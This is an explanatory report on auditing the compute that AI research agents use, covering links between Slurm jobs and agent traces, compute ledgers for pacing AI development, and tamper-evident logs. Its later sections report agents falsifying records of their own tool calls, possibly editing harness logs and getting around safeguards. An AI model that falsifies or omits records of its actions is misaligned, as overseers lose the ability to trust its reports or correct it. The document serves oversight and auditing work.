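The obvious choice is the job number, which Slurm prints when it accepts a job, so it appears in the output of the agent's shell command. Claude Code omits this output from its exported traces unless an administrator turns it on. Even then, according to Anthropic, a tool call that ends in an error records no output. If a script submitted a job and then crashed, the job could run for hours without its number appearing in the exported trace. A site could reduce this risk with a hook, a program that the harness runs at set points such as before or after a tool call. Hooks receive the tool call's identifier, so one could save it alongside the job number.

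The job can also link back to the trace. When tracing is on, Claude Code gives each shell command an environment variable (a named value that programs can read) called TRACEPARENT, which identifies the trace and the tool call that is running. GitHub's *Built-in telemetry support* describes a similar feature that passes this information to tools in the company's own agent software. A Slurm job can inherit the variable. *Job Directives*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, explains that the export option ALL copies the submitting shell's whole environment into the job. If the site stores job environments, SchedMD's sacct command can display them, including the variable.

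This method doesn't require the agent to write anything, but it relies on tracing in Claude Code, a test feature that is off by default. The agent could also change the variable before submitting the job. SSH, the usual program for remote logins, normally passes few environment variables to the other machine, so an agent on a laptop would probably lose the link to its jobs. Environments can also contain passwords and API keys. Zheng and colleagues found 127 exposed API keys on Harvard's cluster in about three weeks, so a site should be careful about saving every job's environment in a database.

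Storing only the trace identifier would be safer. Slurm has a field called KV, which holds a structured document of up to one mebibyte, and a shorter text field called Extra. According to SchedMD's manual, the job's owner can change both fields after the job has ended. An agent using Ana's login counts as the owner. A site that wanted a more reliable link could copy the identifier into AdminComment, which only administrators can change.

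The following example combines these features, which Slurm and Claude Code document separately. Ana asks her agent to test several strengths of blur, and it starts a sub-agent called "sweep" to run the experiment. The trace contains these events:

| Time | Agent | Event | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | main | model request | 43,000 | 1,000 |
| 14:03 | main | starts sweep | | |
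| 14:03 | sweep | model request | 8,000 | 700 |
| 14:04 | sweep | submits job 4110 | | |
| 14:40 | sweep | model request | 11,000 | 500 |
| 14:41 | sweep | submits job 4111 | | |
| 20:45 | main | model request | 47,000 | 1,200 |

Slurm has three jobs for the same day:

| Job | User | GPUs | Elapsed | GPU-hours | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4110 | ana | 4 | 0:30 | 2 | failed |
| 4111 | ana | 4 | 6:00 | 24 | completed |
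| 4112 | ana | 8 | 2:00 | 16 | completed |

An auditor can match the job numbers and add up each agent's compute:

| Person | Agent | Jobs | GPU-hours | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | main | none | 0 | 90,000 | 2,200 |
| Ana | sweep, started by main | 4110, 4111 | 26 | 19,000 | 1,200 |
| Ana | unknown | 4112 | 16 | unknown | unknown |

Slurm alone would show 42 GPU-hours for Ana. The joined record shows that one sub-agent accounted for 26 of them and that it tried again after a failure. Both submissions came from the same prompt, so the auditor can also find the instruction behind them if the site kept the text.

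Job 4112 may have no match because an agent submitted it from a session without tracing, or because the trace data was lost, so nobody should assume that Ana submitted it by hand. According to Anthropic's developer guide, if the program can't reach the system that collects its data, the agent keeps running normally and the data is lost without an error in the application. The harness also sends data in batches, so killing the process loses any data not yet sent. The auditor should list the 16 GPU-hours as unexplained until other evidence turns up.

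Slurm restarts its job numbering when it reaches the maximum, so two unrelated jobs may eventually share a number. SchedMD provides another identifier, the SLUID, that distinguishes such records. An auditor without the SLUID can tell the jobs apart by their submission times.

### Counting tokens

Tokens are harder to assign to jobs than GPU-hours are. In the example, the request at 14:03 clearly led to job 4110 and the one at 14:40 to job 4111. The main agent's first request led to both jobs. In its last request, the agent read the results, which may have shaped the next experiment. Any split of those 90,000 input tokens between the two jobs would be arbitrary. It makes more sense to total tokens by agent or by prompt and show the jobs beside them. Totals by research stage would need further labels.

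An auditor also has to add up the right counters. An agent usually resends much of its earlier conversation with each request, and the provider may cache that text so that it costs less to process. Claude Code counts tokens read from the cache and tokens written to it separately from ordinary input. The input column above combines all three. An auditor who counted only "input" could miss most of the text that the model processed.

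An organisation can compare tokens with GPU-hours by converting both into money. *Athanor* (2026) does this for a four-day campaign in which agents ran experiments on training language models. The GPU time cost $10,800 at $3.49 per GPU-hour. The agents' inference, as counted by Claude Code, made up 9% of the combined cost. A typical agent turn took four seconds, while a reinforcement-learning job took 1.6 hours. At the same GPU price, that sweep's 26 GPU-hours would cost about $91.

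These proportions suggest that the amount spent on something is a poor guide to how much evidence it provides. Most of the money in *Athanor* went on hardware whose records show little about why a job ran, while the agents made their choices during inference, which accounted for 9% of the spending. A site that kept detailed records of its GPU jobs but discarded the traces to save effort would have a record of nearly all its spending and little to explain it.

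### Evidence of who did what

*ASCEND* reports a case in which a joined record would have helped. Liu and colleagues deliberately put an error into a program that used two GPUs. Job 732794 failed after 2 minutes and 47 seconds. Job 732795 started 29 seconds after the failure appeared in the log, with one line of the program corrected, and ran to completion. The researchers kept the job numbers, both versions of the code, the logs and the results.

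They did not keep the agent's transcript or a log of its tool calls. They report that the agent made the repair without human help, but acknowledge that no one can confirm or refute this from the surviving files. A trace of those 29 seconds would have shown whether the agent read the error and edited the file, or whether someone sent it a prompt with the answer. It might still have missed an edit a person made in another window, but the auditor could then have noticed that the file changed without a matching tool call.

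The Harvard study found a wider version of the same problem, in which agents produce code and results quickly but often don't record why they changed something or which run produced a particular result. Zheng and colleagues point out that older workflow systems could capture this information because people specified the steps in advance, whereas an agent changes its plan as it goes. A later reviewer may be unable to tell the run behind a published result from the abandoned attempts. If the trace and the jobs share identifiers, the reviewer can at least put the attempts in order and see which agent made each one.

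### Keeping a person's name on the record

One worry is that people could use an agent's identity to avoid responsibility for what it does. If 48 GPU-hours appear under "agent-17", Ana's lab might treat the overuse as a software fault, even though she wrote the brief and left the agent running overnight. Replacing users' names with agents' names would help a facility identify which program acted, but make it harder to know whom to ask about it.

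This can already happen with agents that work for several people. Anthropic's documentation says that when people call on its Claude Tag feature in a shared channel, Claude works under an identity that belongs to the whole organisation. It warns administrators not to rely on the user fields to find out who made a request. A similar gap arises when a company builds an application that serves many customers through one deployment. By default, the records show the application's credential, not the customer who asked for the work.

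A record can name both the person and the agent. A Slurm entry could keep "ana" in the user field and put the agent's identifier in AdminComment. Anthropic's guide recommends something similar for shared applications, which can attach the requesting person's identity to everything the agent records during that request. PegasusAI Studio already runs agents' jobs under the user's identity and shows separately which agent role handled each message. The objection therefore supports keeping the person's name much more than it supports leaving out the agent's.

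An audit record should also distinguish names that a system has checked from names that a person or agent has entered. A label that Ana or her agent sets may be wrong. Claude Code offers a stronger option for organisations that route its use through a gateway, a service where people sign in first. It adds the signed-in identity after all other labels, so that identity overrides any different username a developer has entered.

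Even if records reliably named both the person and the agent, they would not show what the person had allowed the agent to do. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* argues that the OpenTelemetry fields suit a developer who wants to know which software ran, but not an auditor who wants to know who authorised it, under what limits, and whether it stayed within them. If Ana approved one short test and her agent launched forty long jobs, a record naming both of them on every job would be accurate but would not show that the agent had exceeded its instructions.

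Claude Code records part of this missing information. For each completed tool call, it can show whether permission came from the user at the time, a standing approval, the configuration or a hook. The trace also has a separate entry for time spent waiting for a decision. If Ana approved a 200-line job script after one second, an investigator could reasonably doubt that she had read it. If she had approved all such commands in advance, the record would show that she had allowed them, but not that she knew about this job.

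## The view that all compute should be classified by purpose and audited

Some researchers want AI companies to keep a ledger of all the compute they use, classify each entry by purpose, publish the totals and let auditors check them. Outsiders could then see how much of a company's compute went into making its models more capable and how much into making them safer. They could not learn this from records of the person, agent and permission behind each job, even if those records were complete.

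### Anthropic's figures for one week in July

Anthropic published an estimate of this kind on 17 September 2026. According to Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה*, the company examined how it used all its compute from 13 to 20 July and found that about 6% of the compute it spent on AI research and development (R&D) went to safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists this work as alignment (getting models to do what people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside them) and evaluation. The estimate is part of Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also includes an index of how much research its model Claude leads and statistics on how the company monitors its agents.

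Reducing a week of jobs to one percentage requires deciding how to count work that serves two purposes. Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, so it calls its 6% safety share conservative. The effect depends on how much of this work there was. If 5% of the R&D compute had served both equally, splitting it evenly would have raised the safety share to 8.5%, and counting all of it as safety would have raised it to 11%.

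Business Today reports two more of the company's caveats. Some safety research relies more on human expertise than on compute, so the share of compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety. AI companies also have no standard way to measure this share, so another company's 6% might not be comparable. A single week is also a short sample. If a large training run had begun on 21 July, the safety share would have fallen the following week even if every safety team had used as much compute as before.

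Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, about 12%, measures. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives it as the safety share of research carried out by AI. Business Today and Globes read it the same way. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead reports that AI-driven research made up 12% of all the R&D compute, which would not show how much of that research concerned safety.

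The first reading is very probably right. No other outlet gives EconoTimes's version, which appeared five weeks after the disclosure. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives a range of 6 to 12% for safety depending on the type of research, which makes sense only if both numbers are safety shares. Its wording is loose in other ways. It describes the numbers as shares of all the company's computing resources that went toward "safety monitoring", but the 6% is a share of R&D compute only and covers more than monitoring.

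The first reading also implies an upper limit on the compute used by AI-driven research. If that research used a fraction *x* of all R&D compute, safety work within it used 0.12*x* of the total. This can't be more than the 0.06 that all safety work used, so *x* was at most about one half. If *x* was a quarter, the rest of the company's R&D devoted about 4% of its compute to safety. Safety teams might simply delegate more of their experiments to agents, so the gap between 12% and 4% wouldn't mean that agents prefer safety research when left to choose.

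### Why anyone would want these totals

The disclosure came a few days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Supporters call this pacing, and several versions of it would need compute records sorted by purpose.

The think tank IFP proposes a conditional version, in which experts would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and at what threshold. A company that crossed the threshold would have incentives to move resources out of that research and into serving users, building applications, making models safer or making society more resilient. *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* argues for a hard cap on the total compute a company puts into its internal R&D. It says token taxes, moratoriums on data centres and six-month pauses on training runs are not sufficient by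 themselves, because each has significant downsides. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed reserving some compute for safety and limiting the share available to AI research agents.

A cruder rule would require less classification. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends starting with the simplest option, a temporary pause on improving frontier models. Regulators could, for example, enforce this by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference. An inspector would then only have to check whether any R&D was happening. The other proposals allow some R&D and forbid the rest, so the inspector also has to know what each experiment was for.

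Publishing the totals may be worthwhile even if nobody ever limits anything. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) had already called for metrics beyond capability benchmarks, because benchmarks can't show whether automated research speeds up capabilities more than safety. Comparable figures like Anthropic's, from several companies over several years, would be some evidence on that question.

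### Logging and sorting every workload

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) describes how a company could produce such figures routinely. The company would log its workloads, classify them and publish the totals, and a third-party auditor would then verify what it published.

For the first step, the company builds a database that accounts for all the compute it uses. Every entry records the GPU-hours, the type of GPU and the time window. The other fields depend on the kind of workload:

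| Workload | User | What it ran on | Links to other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | the job's owner | code and datasets | the agent that started it; workloads and agents it started |
| External inference (customers) | API key or login | model, tokens, transcript | whether it feeds into training |
| Internal inference (staff and agents) | API key | model, tokens, transcript | R&D jobs it launched; whether it feeds into training |
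| Monitoring | the job's owner | model, tokens, transcript | the workloads it monitors |

Some customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep their text. For these customers, the ledger holds token counts but no transcripts, so nobody can classify the work by reading it.

A scheduler such as Slurm can already fill in the owner, hardware and hours. The links are the valuable addition when agents do the research. They work like the trace identifiers that a cluster could attach to its Slurm entries, but here every entry must have them. An auditor with a question about a training run can follow its link to the agent that started it, and from there to the transcript in which the agent decided to start it.

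In the second step, AI classifiers and people classify each workload as capabilities or non-capabilities. This is an important change from project tags, where whoever submits the job picks the label. Dean and Larsen count a workload as capabilities if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. The central cases are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal inference that supports this work.

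The sample entries show why the classifier needs more than the metadata. In one R&D job, the user mchen runs the program train.py on the dataset web-mix-v9 for 96,000 GPU-hours, and it's a safe guess that this trains a model. In another, rlopez runs evals.py with rl-envs-v2 for 12,400 GPU-hours. The name rl-envs-v2 suggests environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. A company can use these environments to test a finished model or to train the next one, and someone would have to read the program to find out which rlopez was doing.

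The company also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare machines, downtime and new racks that have not started work. Without this category the shares would not add up to the whole fleet. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company that is not pacing:

| Category | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% |
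| Safeguard classifiers (checks for misuse) | 4% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The 2% is there because a company can learn from its customers' conversations by training on them or on paraphrases of them. Adding it to the 64% gives 66%, the figure Dean and Larsen use elsewhere for the capabilities share of an unpaced company. In their illustration, a company that is pacing devotes 20% to capabilities R&D and 51% to serving customers.

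Anthropic's 6% is a share of R&D compute alone. In the table, non-capabilities work is 4% of the invented company's total compute but about 6% (4 out of 68) of its R&D compute. Two companies with the same research programme could therefore correctly publish 4% and 6% if they used different denominators.

### Weighting the hardware

Before adding anything up, the company has to convert its GPU-hours to a common unit, because an hour on a new chip can do several times as much work as an hour on an old one. Dean and Larsen suggest expressing everything in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia GPU. Each type of chip gets a weight, and the total is the sum over all entries:

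H100-equivalent hours = GPU-hours × weight of the chip

Here is a ledger for another invented company, with invented weights of 2.5 for a newer chip and 0.5 for an older one:

| Entry | Workload | User | GPU type | GPU-hours | Model and data | Weight | H100-equivalent hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R&D | mira | newer | 40,000 | next model, web text | 2.5 | 100,000 |
| 2 | External inference | customers | H100 | 70,000 | released model, customers' tokens | 1.0 | 70,000 |
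| 3 | Internal inference | research agent | H100 | 4,000 | released model, agent's tokens | 1.0 | 4,000 |
| 4 | R&D | research agent | older | 32,000 | error predictor, past answers | 0.5 | 16,000 |

Entry 4 is a company-scale version of the experiment that Ana's agent ended up running, in which one network learns to predict another's mistakes. The agent in entry 3 only launched it. The safety team plans to use the predictor to warn people about unreliable answers, so for now the company classifies both entries as non-capabilities.

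The four entries total 190,000 H100-equivalent hours. If idle machines could have supplied another 10,000, the fleet's capacity was 200,000 hours, of which 50% went to capabilities, 35% to customers and 10% to non-capabilities, while 5% went unused.

If the company had added up the raw hours, safety research would have looked nearly as big as capabilities research, because entries 3 and 4 used 36,000 hours and the training run used 40,000. After weighting, it is one fifth of the size. Companies often keep their newest chips for their largest training runs, so raw hours would probably tend to overstate the share of compute used by smaller projects on older machines.

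The choice of weights is debatable. Training a large model usually depends on a chip's arithmetic speed, while producing text often depends on how fast it reads its memory, and a new chip may improve one much more than the other. If the company had given its newer chip a weight of 2 instead of 2.5, Entry 1 would fall to 80,000 hours and the fleet total to 180,000. The capabilities share would drop from 50% to 44%, even though the jobs were the same. Dean and Larsen ask companies to publish their conversion ratios with the results, so that readers could at least redo the calculation.

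### Publishing the totals

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies make a disclosure every two weeks. It would give the estimated allocation, the methods used to make and audit that estimate, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimated error rate. Each company would also describe perhaps 30 of its non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with a probability that depends on how much compute each one used.

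Sampling projects in proportion to their compute favours those that would distort the total most if mislabelled. With 30 independent draws, a project that used 10% of the non-capabilities compute has a 96% chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.9³⁰). One that used 1% has a 26% chance, but mislabelling it would distort the total only a tenth as much. Readers would see descriptions of the sampled projects and could object if one the company had classified as safety sounded like ordinary model improvement.

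Dean and Larsen argue that the company should publish all this where false statements can be punished. They would start with the safety framework that California's law SB 53 requires of large AI developers, then move to financial disclosures or a regulation with real penalties. They expect this to make companies check their own figures, since the chief executive and board could be liable for errors. They acknowledge that executives might still lie, staff might meet the metric in ways that defeat its purpose, and a group inside the company might mislead its leadership.

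Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations. They would have access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams and would monitor metrics such as the compute shares.

### How large the errors could be

Dean and Larsen do not think these steps are robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company that publishes its allocation voluntarily has little to gain by distorting it when nothing depends on the result. Under a binding limit on capabilities work, the company could get ahead by recording some of that work under another heading, so it would have a reason to misreport just when governments and competitors were relying on the figures.

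They argue that additional auditing could hold the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. This figure is a projection based on their analysis of how well the extra measures would work, not an error rate measured from a real company's audited ledger. It doesn't apply to the four basic steps alone or to Anthropic's estimate.

Whether an error of 6% is acceptable depends on what the ledger is for. If this means six percentage points of all compute, a regulator could easily tell whether a company had cut its capabilities work from 66% to 20%, the shares in Dean and Larsen's two illustrations. Non-capabilities R&D would be much harder to track. Its share in the unpaced illustration is only 4%, which is smaller than the possible error, so the company could double its safety research or abandon it without anyone being sure from the totals. The scheme is therefore much better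 suited to enforcing a large reallocation than to ranking companies by their commitment to safety.

### Deciding what counts as capabilities

Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capabilities compute precisely. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't greatly improve its models with compute classified as non-capabilities. Westover and Sheffield try to draw a boundary that meets this condition in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), published the same day.

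They set three requirements for the definition of "capabilities activities." Restricting the compute spent on these activities should substantially slow AI progress. It should still do so when companies adjust or redescribe their work to stay outside the definition. The definition should also be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on how it classifies an activity, even if they disagree about how much the activity helps capabilities.

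Counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would satisfy all three. Westover and Sheffield accept a more complicated definition, with exclusions, because it leaves companies free to use their remaining compute on safety and allows outside access to models, which spreads both power and information about what the models can do. They would consider dropping the exclusion for narrow safety activities, the one for narrow product development, or both if experts found the definition too hard to apply.

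They would also much rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. Suppose capabilities work is capped at 100,000 hours. If an auditor wrongly counts 20,000 hours of harmless research towards the cap, the company has 80,000 left and progress slows a little more than intended. If the auditor wrongly leaves out 20,000 hours of capabilities research, the company can do 120,000, and it also learns how to describe such work so that it isn't counted. Only the second mistake undermines the first two requirements.

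False positives still matter, because safety research that counts towards the cap draws on the same limited hours as capabilities research, and a company short of hours might well cut the safety research first. A strict definition could therefore reduce the safety research that pacing is supposed to give people time for.

The error predictor in entry 4 is a good test of classifying compute by purpose. Its purpose is to warn people about answers they shouldn't trust, but a company could also use it to find the questions its model gets wrong and train the next model on them, or to filter bad answers out of the training data.

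Under Anthropic's rule, the predictor presumably counts as safety if it does more for safety than for capability, but two honest reviewers could easily disagree about whether it does. Dean and Larsen's rule is stricter, since any positive effect on capabilities is enough to make work count as capabilities, and data filtering is one of their central cases. They would almost certainly move the experiment to capabilities. Westover and Sheffield's preference for false positives also supports that classification. A company might argue that the predictor is a narrow safety activity, but the argument gets weaker the more easily the result could be used in training.

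The stricter approach does better on the third requirement. Reviewers may never agree on how useful the predictor would be for training, but they can probably agree that someone could use it that way. They also don't need to work out what the safety team, or the agent that designed the experiment, intended.

Reclassifying entry 4 also reclassifies entry 3, because the agent's inference served only that experiment. The company's capabilities share rises from 50% to 60%, and its non-capabilities R&D falls from 10% to zero. A defensible decision about a single experiment has removed all the safety research from the company's disclosure, so a low non-capabilities figure under this rule may mean only that a company's safety research is also useful for other things. A figure calculated this way therefore should not be compared with Anthropic's 6%.

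The amount of compute also matters. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little computation as negligible, whatever their purpose. Ana's agent used 24 GPU-hours on its version of the experiment. In a ledger of 200,000 GPU-hours, an auditor could put those 24 in either column without changing any published figure.

### Whether compute measures effort

That last principle invites the objection that, if ideas matter more than GPU hours, a ledger of those hours could be complete and correctly classified but still be a poor guide to what a company achieved or how hard it tried. A researcher can have an important idea without using a GPU, and a company can waste a month of GPU time on a failed run.

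Anthropic concedes much of this for safety research in its caveat about human expertise. Ten people who spend a month reading agents' transcripts may use almost no compute. A reader can't tell from the 6% figure whether the company neglects safety or does a lot of it by hand. A second measure, such as staff time, would help.

The objection about capabilities is that companies keep getting more out of the same hardware. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story by Chan and Huamani, describes a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR examined about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data, up to late October 2026, and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason. Its best guess was that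 the company's own AI had sped up the work. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, concludes more generally that compute alone is a weak basis for pacing, because so much of the acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

Defenders of the ledger have a fairly good answer to the METR finding, which ruled out growth only in training compute. If AI systems are doing more of the research, they do it through inference and the experiments they launch, and Dean and Larsen's ledger counts both as capabilities R&D. Recording only training runs would miss the acceleration, whereas a ledger of all compute would at least show whether the agents' share was growing, though not how much the company gained from each hour of compute.

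*how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* goes further and recommends limiting internal R&D compute to slow algorithmic progress. This assumes that researchers need many experiments to find efficiency gains, and the disagreement is largely about that assumption. If better ideas, from people or agents, can make up for missing experiments, a cap will slow progress less than its supporters expect. The METR study doesn't settle this, because Anthropic had no such cap during the period studied.

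The obvious alternative is to measure results directly. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity reflects efficiency gains, but it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, and differences in how models split text into tokens make it hard to compare models from different companies. On OpenAI's own graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together although almost three years separate them, because most of the progress came from later stages of training. Perplexity also describes a finished model, so it can't show what share of the company's research went to safety.

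Anthropic tracks compute mainly because its allocation shows where developers are focusing their efforts, but also because the company considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). That is convincing for the amount of compute, because an auditor can count a company's chips, and schedulers record how long jobs run on them. It is much less convincing for its purpose, which people or AI classifiers have to judge by reading code and transcripts and applying a disputed definition.

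Percentages can also hide growth. Suppose a company doubles its hardware and cuts its capabilities share from 60% to 30%. Its disclosure would look like a sharp slowdown, but the company would be using as much compute for capabilities research as before. A cap in H100-equivalent hours would catch this, whereas a cap on the share would not. A company with a complete ledger would already have the number of hours.

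## The view that records cannot be relied on to reconstruct what agents did

An auditor who adds up a ledger assumes that it is accurate and complete. Sceptics think this assumption is unsafe for agents, because an agent writes much of the evidence about its own work and may be able to omit, invent or later change records. If so, an organisation that can't watch an agent should restrict what the agent can do instead of relying on reconstructing its actions afterwards.

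### Arizona's ban on autonomous workflows

The University of Arizona has such a restriction on its shared clusters. Its *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* prohibits autonomous workflows, in which agentic AI may act repeatedly, without a person approving each action, until it reaches a goal or threshold that the user set. The policy defines agentic AI as software that can carry out system actions for a user, such as running commands, changing files or submitting jobs. It applies to every user and to any AI software that works through a user's account, credentials or allocation.

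Ana's agent would break the university's rule on its first afternoon. The university's examples of violations include changing code, running it and evaluating the result in a loop, submitting jobs based on earlier results, and directing subagents. Ana's written limit of 500 GPU-hours wouldn't make the work acceptable, because the university doesn't count safeguards that exist only in a prompt or the agent's instructions.

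Some of the university's reasons concern damage, since an agent might flood the cluster with jobs or delete data. It also warns that agents may get around safeguards or take actions that are "difficult to observe or reconstruct". For that reason, after an incident it expects researchers to help staff identify what the agent did.

The ban still allows much AI work. According to the University of Arizona's *Agentic AI*, a shorter version of the policy, researchers may train models, run chatbots and use coding assistants that suggest or edit code under supervision. An agent may also execute commands if the user reviews and approves them. Ana could therefore have her agent prepare the four blur runs, then read the script and approve the submission herself. Investigators could then question her as well as check the records, although she might not have understood everything she approved.

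To enforce the ban, staff need some of the same evidence that the university considers unreliable. They may stop activity that looks like an autonomous agent before they know what the user intended, but they have to notice it first. Zheng and colleagues raised this difficulty as an objection to bans. A ban also gives anyone who ignores it a reason to hide the agent, which could make the records worse.

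Other universities are less strict. A draft guide from CHTC, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's centre for high-throughput computing, lets agents help prepare and troubleshoot jobs but not run the scientific workload directly. Lentner (2026) describes Purdue's approach as "Proactive engagement, not prohibition."

### An agent's record of itself

Sceptics argue that a record is weak evidence against anyone who can write it, leave things out or alter it. Ana's agent writes an entry in the experiment log before and after each run. If the agent had drifted to predicting another network's mistakes but kept writing about blur, the log would mislead everyone who relied on it.

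An agent may be able to change the harness's files, because the harness often runs under the same account. The harness's trace may therefore be less safe than it seems, even though the harness, not the model, records the tool calls. *Hearsay* (2026) goes further and treats the harness as an adversary that may omit, invent or alter entries during or after a run. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents in an OpenAI evaluation had falsified records of their own tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or over 7%. Every case METR found was a small-scale test, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

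Missing log entries are harder to find than false ones. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that no field in a log can reveal an event that was never recorded. An auditor can question a suspicious entry, but a log with a missing entry may look normal.

The sceptic's best point is that the most informative records of an experiment's purpose are mostly the agent's own account of it. *Hearsay* offers some evidence that this matters in practice. Adding an independent ledger of a run to the harness's record did not help examiners answer questions about the run. Most of what they cited from the ledger was the agent's own words, and the ledger could show only that the agent had produced those words, not that they were true.

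### Who writes each record

Defenders of records can reply that an auditor doesn't have to trust them all equally. Zhao argues that anyone who makes a checkable claim about an agent should first name the policy it concerns, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes each one. The records of Ana's job, starting with those her agent controls most, would look like this:

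| Writer | What it records | Could the agent falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | experiment log, commit messages, job tags | yes, at the time of writing |
| Harness | tool calls and their results | possibly, if the agent can change the harness or its files |
| Scheduler | GPUs assigned, start and end times | not without administrator rights |
| Operating system | programs started, files changed | not without administrator rights |
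| Hardware meter | energy, utilisation | not directly, though it chooses what the GPUs run |

This order depends on how a site sets up its machines. If an agent gained administrator rights on one compute node, it could probably alter the operating system's records there, but not the scheduler's database on another machine. An auditor should also judge each field of a Slurm entry separately, because the submitter writes some of them.

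An independent record can expose a false entry in an agent's log even if the record contains nothing about the experiment's purpose. For example, a record of idle GPUs would contradict a log that described continuous training.

Zhao gives an invented example in which a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. For one email, the records from the agent, the server that issues permissions and the mail gateway all show the same recipient and attachment. For a second, the gateway recorded a delivery but the server's log has no matching permission. This disproves the firm's claim, provided the server's log is complete. For a third, the firm has lost the server's log for that hour, so nobody can determine whether the email complied.

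An auditor can therefore disprove an agent's claim much more easily than confirm it. Suppose Ana's agent reports that it used all its GPU-hours on the classifier. An auditor could disprove this by finding one job that ran an unrelated program, but to confirm it, they would have to show that the records covered every job and that every job served the classifier.

### What a hash chain proves

Even a truthful log entry is of little use if someone can change it later. The simplest protection is to store the log under an account that the agent can't use, preferably on another machine. In *Hearsay*, a process outside the harness's control logs every request to the model, every reply, every program started and every file changed. *aiAuthZ* (2026) keeps its audit log off the agent's machine. If the account permissions work, an auditor knows that the agent didn't edit the log, but an administrator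 still could have.

Append-only storage accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones through its normal controls. It shows that an entry is still what its writer submitted.

A hash chain makes changes detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different fingerprint. The logging program calculates each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash:

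hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, contents of entry *n*)

Suppose entry 2 in Ana's log gives the blur strength as 0.2, and someone later changes it to 0.4. The new contents don't produce the stored hash. If that person also replaces the hash of entry 2, the new hash doesn't match the one used to calculate the hash of entry 3, so they would have to replace every later hash in the log as well.

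Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested an agent recorder that combines hash chains with summaries published on a public blockchain. On synthetic workloads, it detected every edit, deletion and reordering, as well as every attempt to show different histories to different people, with no false alarms. It added only about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event.

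A chain kept entirely in one place offers less protection. Someone who controls both the log and the program that checks it can rewrite the log from any point and recalculate all the later hashes. Deleting the end of the log is even simpler because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) explains, the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. A log that has lost its last hundred entries looks like one that was always shorter. To detect the deletion, someone else has to keep a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries.

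How much this matters depends on whom the auditor distrusts. If Ana's university worries only about her agent, it can keep the log itself, and Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for an internal audit. But *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log run by the operator may reveal tampering but still requires readers to trust the operator. If an AI company wanted to convince a regulator, the regulator would want the latest hash deposited somewhere the company can't change it.

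None of this helps with an entry that was false from the start. Suppose Ana's agent writes that it tested four strengths of blur when it had run something else. The system hashes the sentence, stores it and sends the hash to a regulator. A year later, an auditor can prove that nobody has altered the sentence, but it is still false. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their recorder can't guarantee the truth of new entries once an attacker controls the agent's machine, and that it isn't designed to ensure that every event reaches the log. An auditor needs a second record to look for false or missing entries.

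### Comparing the records with the hardware

*Hearsay* compares the harness's record with the independent ledger. Events that appear only in the ledger are omissions from the record, and those that appear only in the record are fabrications or rewrites.

On a cluster, the database of a scheduler such as Slurm can serve as an independent record of the jobs an agent ran, provided users can't reach the GPUs any other way. Suppose the agent's log lists jobs 4120, 4121 and 4122, but Slurm's database lists 4120, 4121 and 4123. The agent left out job 4123 and reported a job that Slurm never ran, perhaps because the agent wrote 4122 instead of 4123.

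Reconciliation applies the same idea to totals. A cluster with 1,000 GPUs has 1,000 × 24 × 7 = 168,000 GPU-hours available in a week. An auditor might account for them like this:

| | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Total available | 168,000 |
| Idle | −20,000 |
| Under repair | −3,000 |
| Attributed to recorded jobs | −139,000 |
| Unexplained | 6,000 |

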